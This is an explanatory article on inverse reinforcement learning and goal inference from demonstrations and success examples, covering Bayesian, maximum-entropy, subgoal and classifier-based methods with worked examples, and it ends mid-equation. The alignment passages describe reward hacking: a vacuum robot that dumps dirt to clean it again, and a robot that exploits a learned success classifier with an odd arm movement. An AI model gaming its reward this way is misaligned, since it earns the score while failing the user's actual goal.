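# Inferring task goals from demonstrations and final states in inverse reinforcement learning

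## Goals, rewards and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns numerical scores to states or actions, and the problem as finding the scores that best explain what the agent did. In many applications, a machine observes a person doing a job that the machine must later do itself. Economists independently arrived at nearly the same problem while trying to infer people's preferences from their choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have developed much the same mathematics.

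Suppose a user wants a robot arm to seat a small plastic part in a slot. The far edge of the part has to hook under a lip before the near edge will click down. The user can teach this by guiding the arm through the whole job while the robot records, or by seating the part by hand and letting the robot's camera record the result. Neither record contains the goal, so the robot has to infer it, which requires a formal description of the task.

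### The Markov decision process

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, which starts from the *state*, the situation at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future, however the system got there. For the arm, the state might hold the joint angles, the position and tilt of the part, and whether the gripper is open. Someone has to choose these variables. In the textbook's example, position, orientation and velocity may be enough to model a car in city traffic, while a model of a racing car also needs to include the engine, tyres and suspension. The choice limits which goals are available later. If no variable records scratches on the part, no goal built from those variables can penalise scratching it.

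An *action* is a command the robot can issue, such as a small joint movement. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action, since the same action can have different results, such as when a part sometimes slips in the gripper. The *reward function* scores each state, or each action in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *discount factor* is a number, usually just below 1, that reduces a reward more the later it arrives. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

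In symbols, the process is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, R the reward function and γ the discount factor. A policy is π(a | s). From a starting state s₀ its value is

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E averages over the chance in the dynamics and in the policy. Where only the state matters, R(s, a) shortens to R(s). An optimal policy has the highest value available from every state, and that highest value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

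V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

The equation breaks a long plan into single steps. The best achievable total reward is the reward now plus the discounted best total from the state the action leads to. The quantity in brackets, written Q*(s, a), is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally from then on.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Similarly, a reward of the form R(s, a) can depend on past events only if the state records them. For example, if the user wants the slot wiped clean before the part goes in, the state needs a variable for whether it was wiped.

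Reinforcement learning starts from a known source of reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high value. This is reasonable for chess, where the reward is undisputed. Rawat and Rust give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no predefined reward, and even a plausible hand-written one tends to leave things out. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway, which receives +1 for any action that brings its speed closer to that of the car already in the lane and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward covers speed but omits the merging car's distance from the cars in front and behind, and adding those distances requires more terms and more tuning.

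### The inverse problem

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. In Russell's problem statement, as reproduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012), the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

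Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, put this into the terms of a Markov decision process. The learner knows S, A, P and γ. It also has behaviour which it takes to be optimal. It must find R. The paper derives three algorithms. Two of them suppose that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and they differ in whether the reward is a table with one entry per state or a weighted sum of known quantities. The third works from what a robot would really have, a finite set of recorded trajectories:

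D = {τ₁, …, τ_N}, where each τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

A robot needs a policy to act, but Ng and Russell had two motives for inferring the reward function. The first was scientific, since reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and nobody can observe an animal's reward function directly. The second was practical, because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them. If the slot moves ten centimetres to the left, a recorded list of joint movements is useless, but the robot can plan again from a reward for "part seated in slot".

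The argument is good, but it depends on the learner having found the right reward. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), and Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which fit equally well can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. In practice the approach can still work at a very large scale. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

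### Copying actions without inferring a goal

Behavioural cloning learns a policy without using a reward. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Gammelli and colleagues describe four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy π_θ (such as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ), choosing a loss that measures how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and adjusting θ until the loss is small. One common loss is the average of −log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions.

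Behavioural cloning needs no model of the dynamics and, as Rawat and Rust note, need not assume that the expert's actions were optimal, since it only predicts them. But errors can compound when the robot acts on its own predictions. If the arm drifts three millimetres to the left of any position in the recordings, the policy has no examples from there, so its next action is a little worse and the arm drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the recorded states and the states the robot reaches covariate shift. They compare cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction and can fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers a reward might find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs,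 and can apply this anywhere in the city.

Engineers can reduce the drift with a method called DAgger. The robot runs its current policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state the robot reached, and the engineers add these answers to the data and retrain the policy. The new policy copies the expert better but still contains no inferred goal. Neither does a variant that takes a target state ω as an extra input, π(a | s, ω), and is trained on recordings labelled with the states they reached. Such a policy can learn to reach many different targets, but somebody has to supply ω.

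### Three forms of goal

A learner may infer a full reward function, a single target state or a set of acceptable states. A reward function carries the most information. For the slot task, it could give 10 points for a seated part, subtract a little for each newton of force above some limit and subtract more for scraping the casing, so the robot has to trade speed against care. A target state, written s*, specifies only that this part is in this slot at one exact position and tilt. A set of acceptable states, written G, might contain every state in which the part is fully seated, regardless of which way the label faces or where the arm has moved afterwards.

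Reinforcement learning needs a reward to work with, and both of the barer forms convert easily:

- for a target state, R(s) = 1 if s = s*, and 0 otherwise;
- for a set, R(s) = 1 if s is in G, and 0 otherwise.

A target state is a set of goal states with one member, and a set of goal states is a reward function with only two values. A reward function can also express a target state. One of the reward functions in Ng and Russell's paper, which The Gradient reprints, rewards only a single state.

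The 0-and-1 reward has a simple meaning if each attempt ends at its first success. An attempt then collects at most one reward of 1. If the arm first reaches G after K steps, that reward is worth γ^K, so

V^π(s₀) = E[ γ^K ],

with γ^K counting as 0 when the arm never gets there. Take γ = 0.95. Seating the part at step 10 is worth about 0.60, and seating it at step 20 about 0.36. With γ = 1, which is harmless here because the sum has at most one non-zero term, the value is just the probability that the part ends up in the slot. A robot that maximises this reward will succeed often and, with discounting, soon. Nothing else counts. Slamming the part home at step 10 scores higher than easing it in at step 11.

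A real robot arm also cannot reach a target state exactly, so in practice the target comes with a success tolerance ε. Any outcome within distance ε of the target counts as success, so the goal becomes a set of states rather than a single one.

### What each kind of evidence contains

When the user guides the arm, the robot records a demonstration, a sequence of states and usually actions that ends in a final state s_T. The demonstration includes the route, such as how high the arm lifted the part and from which side it came in, and the order of steps, such as putting the far edge under the lip before lowering the near edge. If the user finished the job, s_T contains the result. But the recording doesn't indicate which of these details mattered to the user. The arm may have swung wide only because a coffee mug was on the bench. Gammelli and colleagues treat separating relevant from irrelevant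 details as a central challenge of learning from demonstrations. They also warn that an expert with a different body may demonstrate actions the robot cannot perform. Guiding the robot's own arm largely avoids that problem, while using a video of human hands would not.

The part that the user seated by hand is a success example, meaning a state supplied by the user in which the task is complete. Robohub, a robotics website, describes a setting in which a learner infers a reward from a set of such states provided by a supervisor, much as in inverse reinforcement learning but without full demonstrations. The robot sees the result but not the movements that led to it or their order. This may not matter much for the lip, since a robot that tries enough movements can discover that the far edge has to go first. But a picture of the seated part looks the same whether or not there is dust underneath,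 so the robot cannot learn from it whether the user cares about wiping the slot. A single example also includes incidental details, such as the direction of the label or the light that day. It contains no failures either, so the robot has not seen what a part looks like when it is almost seated.

Success examples require less from the user than demonstrations do. The Gradient points out that people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running correctly, though almost nobody could write down the controls to make it run. Even when a person can perform a task, demonstrating it may be a clumsy way to communicate what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of wanting coffee at eight every morning, which is much easier to ask for than to demonstrate several days in a row.

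### Optimising the inferred goal

Goal inference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, because a learner optimises the goal it infers from the evidence, which may differ from the user's actual goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, formally defines the alignment problem as a game in which the human and the robot are both scored by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

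They illustrate the danger with a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The same problem arises with the arm if the robot infers that the user values the *act* of seating a part and attempts do not end at the first success. The optimal policy is then to pull the part out and seat it again, indefinitely. If the reward were for the *state* of being seated, the robot would leave the part in place. A single demonstration contains one act of seating and one seated part, so it is consistent with both rewards.

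Rewards from a learned success classifier can go wrong in the same way. Such a classifier estimates the probability that a task is complete from the robot's observations. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot trained with this kind of reward to push a green object onto a red marker. After training, the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The robot had found a peculiar arm movement that produced the high score, and the classifier's training data contained no failures of that kind.

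## Inferring a goal from a whole demonstration

The route a person takes in a demonstration can help distinguish between possible goals long before they reach one. If their hand passes one slot and moves toward another, the first slot becomes a less likely target. How much less likely depends on how reliably the person takes the direct route, so inferring a goal from behaviour requires a model of how people act.

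### Bayes' rule over candidate goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the simplest form of the calculation, as a theory of how people interpret each other's movements. Before seeing any movement, the observer has a list of candidate goals and a prior probability P(g) for each, which reflects how common that goal is.

The observer then predicts how a person with each goal would act. In the paper's mazes every move costs a little until the person arrives, so the best plan is the shortest path. People do not always follow the best plan, so the model makes them Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions have exponentially higher probability:

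P(a | s, g) = exp( β [ Q*_g(s, a) − V*_g(s) ] ) / N_g(s).

The bracketed term is what action a loses compared with the best action available when g is the goal. The normalising term N_g(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Finally, the observer multiplies these probabilities over the actions seen so far and applies Bayes' rule:

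P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t, g).

Suppose goals A and B both lie 6 steps from the start. The person takes 3 steps and is now 3 steps from A and 5 from B. These steps are on a shortest route to A, since 3 + 3 = 6. Reaching B will take at least 3 + 5 = 8 steps in total, so the person has wasted 2 steps if B is the goal. If the normalising terms are equal for the two goals, the losses add up and each goal gets the weight exp(−β × wasted steps). With even priors and β = 1, A has weight 1 and B has weight e⁻² ≈ 0.14, which gives A a probability of 0.88. With β = 0.2, which describes a more careless person, B's weight is 0.67 and A's probability is only 0.60, so the same three steps are weaker evidence for A.

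The prior matters too. If this person goes to B nine times as often as to A, A's probability at β = 1 drops from 0.88 to 0.45.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move through mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When an alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated B less likely well before the alien turned toward any goal. The average ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the alien has one fixed goal, and at 0.97 with a model in which it can change goals.

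However, a crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96. The full calculation and the crude rule gave similar predictions for most of the animations, and the difference came from a small group of trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In a second experiment, a new group judged what goal the alien had at an earlier point on its path. The fixed-goal model fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model stayed at 0.95.

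The fixed-goal model also needed a much lower β to fit the first experiment (0.5 against 2.0), because it could account for detours only as noise. All of these figures measure agreement with human observers, not whether the inferred goal was correct.

### From a short list to every reward function

A list of goals works for a maze with three letters in it. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same rule to every possible reward function over a finite set of states. Their likelihood is the Boltzmann model again. A reward function R scores well if the recorded actions have high values under it:

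P(actions | R) ∝ exp( β Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i, R) ).

(They write α for β.) The model assumes that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so it excludes someone who is still exploring or learning the task.

The prior is now over reward functions, and it can reflect the kind of task. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that concentrates each state's reward near the bottom or the top of the range, since most states are worth little and a few are worth a lot. One of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithms is a special case that returns the most probable reward function when the prior favours rewards near zero and the learner knows the expert's complete, optimal policy.

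There are too many reward functions to list, so the method samples them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. The algorithm starts from a random reward function on a grid and finds its optimal policy. It then picks a neighbouring reward function and checks whether the old policy is still optimal. If not, a few steps of standard planning from the old policy are usually enough to find the new optimal one, because neighbouring reward functions tend to have similar optimal policies. The algorithm moves to the neighbour with a probability that depends on how well the neighbour explains the data compared with the current reward function. After many moves, the reward functions it has visited form a sample from the posterior.

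The robot must still choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean of the posterior rewards. If the posterior gives slot A a probability of 0.88 and slot B 0.12, the robot plans as though a part in A were worth 0.88 and a part in B 0.12. This is the best way to act without further information, but the mean discards the uncertainty. A state that is certainly worth 0.5 has the same mean as a state with an even chance of being worth 1 or 0, although asking the user would help only in the second case.

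In tests on random simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The "experts" were programs that had learned the tasks imperfectly or planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each state s by a list of features f_s, such as the type of road or whether the part is scraping the casing, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·f_s with unknown weights θ. Summing the features along a path ζ gives f_ζ, so the path's total reward is θ·f_ζ. Averaging f_ζ over the demonstrations gives the person's typical feature counts, f̃.

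The learner looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same average counts:

Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃.

If the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, matching the counts guarantees the same average reward as the person gets, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over paths match the counts, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). This distribution adds no preference between paths beyond what is needed to match the counts.

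Finding it is a constrained maximisation. Attach multipliers θ to the feature constraint and λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each path to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ·f_ζ′).

The multipliers are the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path e times as likely. There is no separate β because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

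To fit θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model predicts, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ = f̃ − Σ_s D_s f_s,

where D_s is the expected number of visits to state s. If the person shows more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up. If the person shows less, it goes down.

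Suppose two routes lead to the slot and differ only in that one scrapes the casing. The user scrapes it in 2 of 10 demonstrations, so f̃ = 0.2. At θ = 0 the model predicts scraping half the time, and the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The weight falls until the model also predicts 0.2, at θ = log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. If the user never scrapes the casing, no finite weight matches the demonstrations, and the learner needs a penalty on large weights to keep θ from falling indefinitely.

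There are far too many paths to list in a realistic task, so the algorithm alternates between solving for a policy and updating the reward:

1. With the current weights, work backwards from the end of the task, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state and each action.
2. Divide each action's sum by its state's sum. The results are action probabilities, in other words a policy.
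3. Run this policy forward from the starting state to get the expected visits D_s.
4. Compare the predicted feature counts with f̃, move θ a little along the gradient, and start again.

When the dynamics are deterministic, L(θ) has a single peak, so the loop can't get stuck on a poor local solution. Later work, such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), still builds on the same likelihood and gradient.

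Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map with more than 300,000 road segments. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8 per cent of the distance. The overlap was 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route and 77.3 per cent, only slightly less than the new method, for a Boltzmann model of single actions.

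The two models also differ in principle. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the goal, and two of them share their first move. The action model splits probability evenly at the first junction, so the two routes that share a move get 25 per cent each and the other gets 50. The path model gives each route a third. An action model can therefore give a route a lower probability merely because it passes through more junctions.

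Once the model has its weights, it can also infer an unknown destination. For a driver who has gone from a to b,

P(dest | path so far) ∝ P(dest) × [ Σ exp(θ·f_ζ) over routes from b to dest ] / [ Σ exp(θ·f_ζ) over routes from a to dest ].

This generalizes the wasted-steps rule. In the earlier example, if each step lowers the reward by β and each sum includes only the shortest route, A gets e^(6β − 3β) and B gets e^(6β − 5β). Their ratio is e^(2β), the same as before.

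The 2008 method assumes, as an approximation, that randomness in the dynamics has little effect on behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists this among the method's main theoretical drawbacks. The model weights each path by the probability of its chance events times its exponentiated reward, a form written out in full in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and this gives lucky outcomes too much weight. Suppose one action earns 6 for certain and another earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, 5 on average. The gamble's weight is about e¹⁰/2 against e⁶ for the safe action, so the model predicts that the person will gamble about 96 per cent of the time. A 2010 successor, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, averages reward over the chance outcomes before exponentiating and predicts 27 per cent.

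### Predicting the path and predicting the goal

All of these methods infer the goal indirectly, by fitting a model of how people move given their goal and then inverting it with Bayes' rule. The result is exact if the model is exact, but a model fitted to a few hundred recordings is only approximate, and the fitting procedure may favor details of the movement that don't help identify the goal.

Suppose a person reaches for object A, and two models each assign a probability to the observed path. The first gives it 0.10 if the target is A and 0.09 if the target is B. The second gives it 0.02 for A and 0.002 for B. Training on trajectories favors the first model, because 0.10 is higher than 0.02. But with equal priors, the first model gives A a probability of only 0.53, while the second gives it 0.91. A model can assign high probability to observed paths by capturing how arms move regardless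 of target, which doesn't help identify the target.

Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, therefore train the reward weights to maximise the probability of the correct goal. The gradient becomes

∇ log P(g | path) = ∇ log P(path | g) − Σ_g′ P(g′ | path) ∇ log P(path | g′).

The first term makes the observed path more likely under the true goal. The second makes it less likely under every goal, in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns to that goal, so among the wrong goals it has the largest effect on the most probable one. This objective can have several local maxima, so Gaurav and Ziebart start with the weights from ordinary trajectory training and improve them.

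Their main test used recordings of 18 people moving their own arms in front of a camera to steer a Baxter robot's arm toward one of several hanging balls. The balls hung in different places in the test than in training. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct goal first out of five.

| Share of the reach observed | Nearest ball | Trained on trajectories | Trained on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
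| 20% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 92.8% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes in the middle of the reach. At 20 per cent, the arm's motion barely shows which ball it is heading for, and by 80 per cent even guessing the nearest ball is always right. But the middle is when a prediction is useful to a robot that has to get out of the way or hand something over.

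A second test, on videos of everyday activities such as pouring and opening, gave more mixed results. Training on goals raised accuracy at the 60 per cent mark from 84.1 to 90.1 per cent. But recall, the share of an activity's cases that the model finds, fell from 94.2 to 87.5 per cent when averaged equally across activities, so the model did worse on some of them.

### One learned policy per goal

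So far the model of the person has been a planner with some noise added, which fits badly if the person has habits. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery store in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Going north first and going east first are equally short ways to the store, but this person always goes north, through a park. If the person sets off east, a recogniser that assumes shortest paths assigns about equal probability to the store and the workplace, whereas anyone who knew the person's habit would say they were going to work.

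GRAIL learns such habits from recordings. For every candidate goal g it collects demonstrations of the person pursuing that goal and trains a separate policy π_g to imitate them. To recognise a goal from new behaviour, it asks each policy what it would have done in the states observed, and compares this with what the person did:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ_t ‖ π_g(s_t) − a_t ‖².

The method selects the goal with the highest score. It is fast because it needs no planning at this stage, only one pass of the data through each policy. It has no prior over goals and returns no probability, so in the example it could identify the workplace as the goal but could not provide a confidence level.

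Elhadad and colleagues trained the policies using behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a second network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and AIRL also learns a reward function. In a small simulated grid, the team compared these methods with GRAQL, an earlier recogniser that learns by trial and error how valuable each action is for each goal and does not use the demonstrations. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

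The first experiment recreated the walk through the park, with two goals and an agent that had a fixed favourite among the shortest routes to each. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of a path, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1.0. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. The next experiments used up to six goals and compared shortest paths with paths on which the agent kept making needless turns. These are the results for six goals:

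| Behaviour and share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Needless turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Cloning does worse than GRAQL when the agent takes the shortest path and much better when it doesn't. But with only two goals and 10 per cent of the path visible, GRAQL did better in both cases. When a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets with noisy movements, GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of another recogniser trained by reinforcement learning.

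The comparison on habits is somewhat uneven, since GRAIL was trained on recordings of the agent whose goals it was inferring and GRAQL was not. It does show that a few recordings can be enough to learn a habit, as Elhadad and colleagues used seven per goal in the grid. The habits were artificial and very regular, and real ones would presumably take more data. GRAIL also needs new demonstrations if the store moves, because it scores behaviour with policies and not with an inferred reward. It needs a full list of candidate goals in advance, so if the person is going to the dentist it will still output "store" or "work".

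### Tasks with several stages

Seating the part in its slot takes several movements. A single reward function that explains all of them has to be complicated, and for some tasks none exists. For example, if a robot drives from its dock to a station and back, and its state records only its position, no reward function explains the round trip, because the robot should stay wherever the reward is highest, whether that is the dock or the station.

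*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) splits the demonstration into groups of state-action pairs and explains each group by a single target state, called its subgoal. Within each group, the person is Boltzmann-rational, as before. The trip to the station and back becomes two groups with two subgoals.

The number of groups is unknown, so the method uses a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, which assigns state-action pairs to groups one at a time, like customers being seated at tables. Each pair joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant η. If η = 1 and nine pairs are already in groups of six and three, the tenth joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new group with probability 0.1. New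 subgoals can always appear, but the prior makes them unlikely, so the method adds one only if it explains the actions noticeably better.

The algorithm alternates between randomly drawing subgoals and randomly drawing groups. It first draws a new subgoal for each group while keeping the groups fixed, favouring states that make the group's actions look sensible. It then keeps the subgoals fixed and draws a new group for each state-action pair, based on the prior and how well each subgoal explains that action. After many rounds, the draws approximate the posterior over groupings and subgoals.

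Michini and How speed this up by considering only states that the person visited as possible subgoals. The algorithm can then solve the planning problem once for each visited state, before sampling begins, whereas most other methods solve it again every time the reward changes. The restriction assumes that the person reached every subgoal. If the person tried to hook the far edge under the lip and gave up, the hooked position can't be considered as a subgoal. The model also groups actions without regard to their order, so loops cause no difficulty, but a robot that has to hook the far edge before lowering the near one must get the sequence from the recording's timestamps.

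Subgoals say where to go and nothing about how to get there. If the user keeps the part level throughout a long movement, a learner that has only subgoals must string many of them along the path to reproduce it, and they will fit that one path too closely. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), give each group a subgoal and a set of constraints that hold only during that stage. A constraint keeps a feature f close to the average value f̂ that it had in the demonstration:

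| f − f̂ | ≤ ζ,

where ζ sets how tight the constraint is. The planner then treats any state that breaks an active constraint as unreachable.

Park and colleagues infer a task's goal and constraints together from one demonstration. In their example, a person passes a clamp along a straight pipe. The method learns the endpoint and that the clamp should stay aligned with the pipe and at a certain distance from it. Because these constraints are defined relative to the pipe, not the room, a robot can use them to plan a path along a pipe with several bends. The researchers demonstrated the method on a real robot arm with two tool-handling tasks.

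One demonstration is weak evidence for a constraint. The method looks for features that stayed steady, and a feature can stay steady by accident. If the user happened to hold the part 20 centimetres above the bench all the way, height looks as much like a requirement as tilt does. To keep the search manageable, the method imposes either all the steady features in a stage or none, so it can't keep the tilt and drop the height.

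### When the motion reveals what the outcome hides

In tasks with several stages, some changes to the scene are only side effects. For example, a cook moves a box of crackers from the counter into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The cook may have wanted the crackers stored, or the box may have been in the way of the bowl. The sequence of actions and the final state are the same in both cases.

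*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) uses the exact path of the box to infer why the person moved it. For each movement, the method compares two possible goals: the person wanted the box in storage, or wanted it clear of the path that the bowl later took. A motion planner finds the lowest-cost way to achieve each goal, and the method measures how much of the actual movement was wasted if that was the goal. The formula is the same as in the two-goal example, except that it uses the cost of a movement instead of the number of steps.

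Suppose the storage area begins 20 centimetres away, but the box doesn't clear the bowl's path until it has moved 35. If the cook moves it 35 centimetres and stops, clearing the way is the better explanation, because storing the box would have taken only 20. If the box is clear after 10 centimetres and the cook carries it 30 to reach storage, storing it is the better explanation. When both goals need the same movement, the path doesn't distinguish them, and the inference depends on the prior. The method also relies on the cook trying to make the goal evident, as people tend to do when teaching.

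After judging every movement, the system drops results that only served a later step, such as the bowl being on the stove if the cook later serves from it at the table. The remaining facts, which should be true at the end, form the inferred goal.

Huang and colleagues recorded 96 videos of 24 cooking tasks in a mock kitchen, where a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box initially blocked one of the steps. They counted an inferred goal as correct only if it matched the true list of facts exactly. In the table, precision is the share of inferred facts that belonged to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's facts that the method found.

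| Method | Precision | Recall | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Everything the person's actions achieved | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Best earlier goal-recognition method tested | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Motion reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

Inferring the goal from the last frame identifies nearly everything the cook wanted, but it also includes so many side effects that the list of goals is never correct. Motion reasoning removes most of the side effects but sometimes removes a real goal too.

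VentureBeat reported an improvement in "task success" of over 20 per cent. That figure refers to the share of inferred goal lists that were exactly correct, which rose by 21 percentage points, from 26 to 47 per cent. It does not measure a robot's attempts at the tasks. More than half of the lists still failed, though a single wrong or missing fact was enough for a list to fail.

Huang and colleagues gave a robot arm in a real kitchen a goal inferred from one of the videos. In the video, the person moved the sugar box out of the way before cooking the spam. In the real kitchen, the box was not in the way, so the robot left it where it was and cooked the spam. They did not report a success rate for the robot trial.

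## Learning a goal from examples of the finished task

A user who seats twenty parts by hand and photographs each one gives the robot twenty examples of success but no record of the movements. The methods of the previous section require a demonstrated path, so they don't apply here. The robot needs a rule that separates pictures of the finished job from all other pictures, and a policy that reaches states the rule classifies as finished.

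### A success classifier as the reward

The simplest method trains a neural network D(s) as a success classifier. The user's examples are the positives, labeled 1, and states from another source are the negatives, labeled 0. Training increases log D(s) on the positives and log(1 − D(s)) on the negatives. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses D(s) or its logarithm as the reward.

If the two sets are the same size, the best possible classifier is

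D(s) = p₊(s) / [ p₊(s) + p₋(s) ],

where p₊(s) and p₋(s) are how often s occurs among the positives and the negatives. The score therefore depends on the negatives as much as on the user's examples. Suppose engineers collect negatives by letting the arm move at random. Random movement almost never brings a part near the slot, so the classifier can tell the two sets apart just by checking whether a part is near the slot. A part resting crookedly on the lip then scores almost as high as a seated one, and pressing it down earns the robot next to nothing.

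Engineers can add near misses to the negatives, but they would have to think of every one in advance. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. That can take the robot to states that are in neither the positives nor the negatives, where the network's output could be anything. The robot described earlier, whose odd arm movement fooled its classifier, had found such a state.

### Retraining the classifier on the robot's own attempts

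Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, propose a method called VICE that keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns. They start by replacing the reward with an event. At each step t, a variable e_t is 1 if the event the user cares about happens, such as the part being seated, and 0 if it doesn't. The robot never observes e_t. It has only a probability, whose logarithm takes the place of the reward:

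r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a).

The user may want the event to happen in different ways, and the method has a separate query for each:

- ALL: the event happens at every step, as in keeping a unicycle balanced.
- AT: the event happens at one chosen step t*, such as the end of the attempt.
- ANY: the event happens at least once before the attempt ends.

The choice among ALL, AT and ANY can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an attempt lasts three steps. The robot can leave the part on the lip, where the event probability is 0.4 at every step, or lift it and press it into place, with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Under ALL, the probabilities multiply, so leaving the part on the lip is better (0.064 against 0.009). Pressing it into place is better under AT with t* = 3 (0.9 against 0.4) and under ANY (0.919 against 0.784).

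The ANY figures come from a backup equation that works from the end of the attempt to the start:

exp Q(s, a) = p + (1 − p) × E[ exp V(s′) ],

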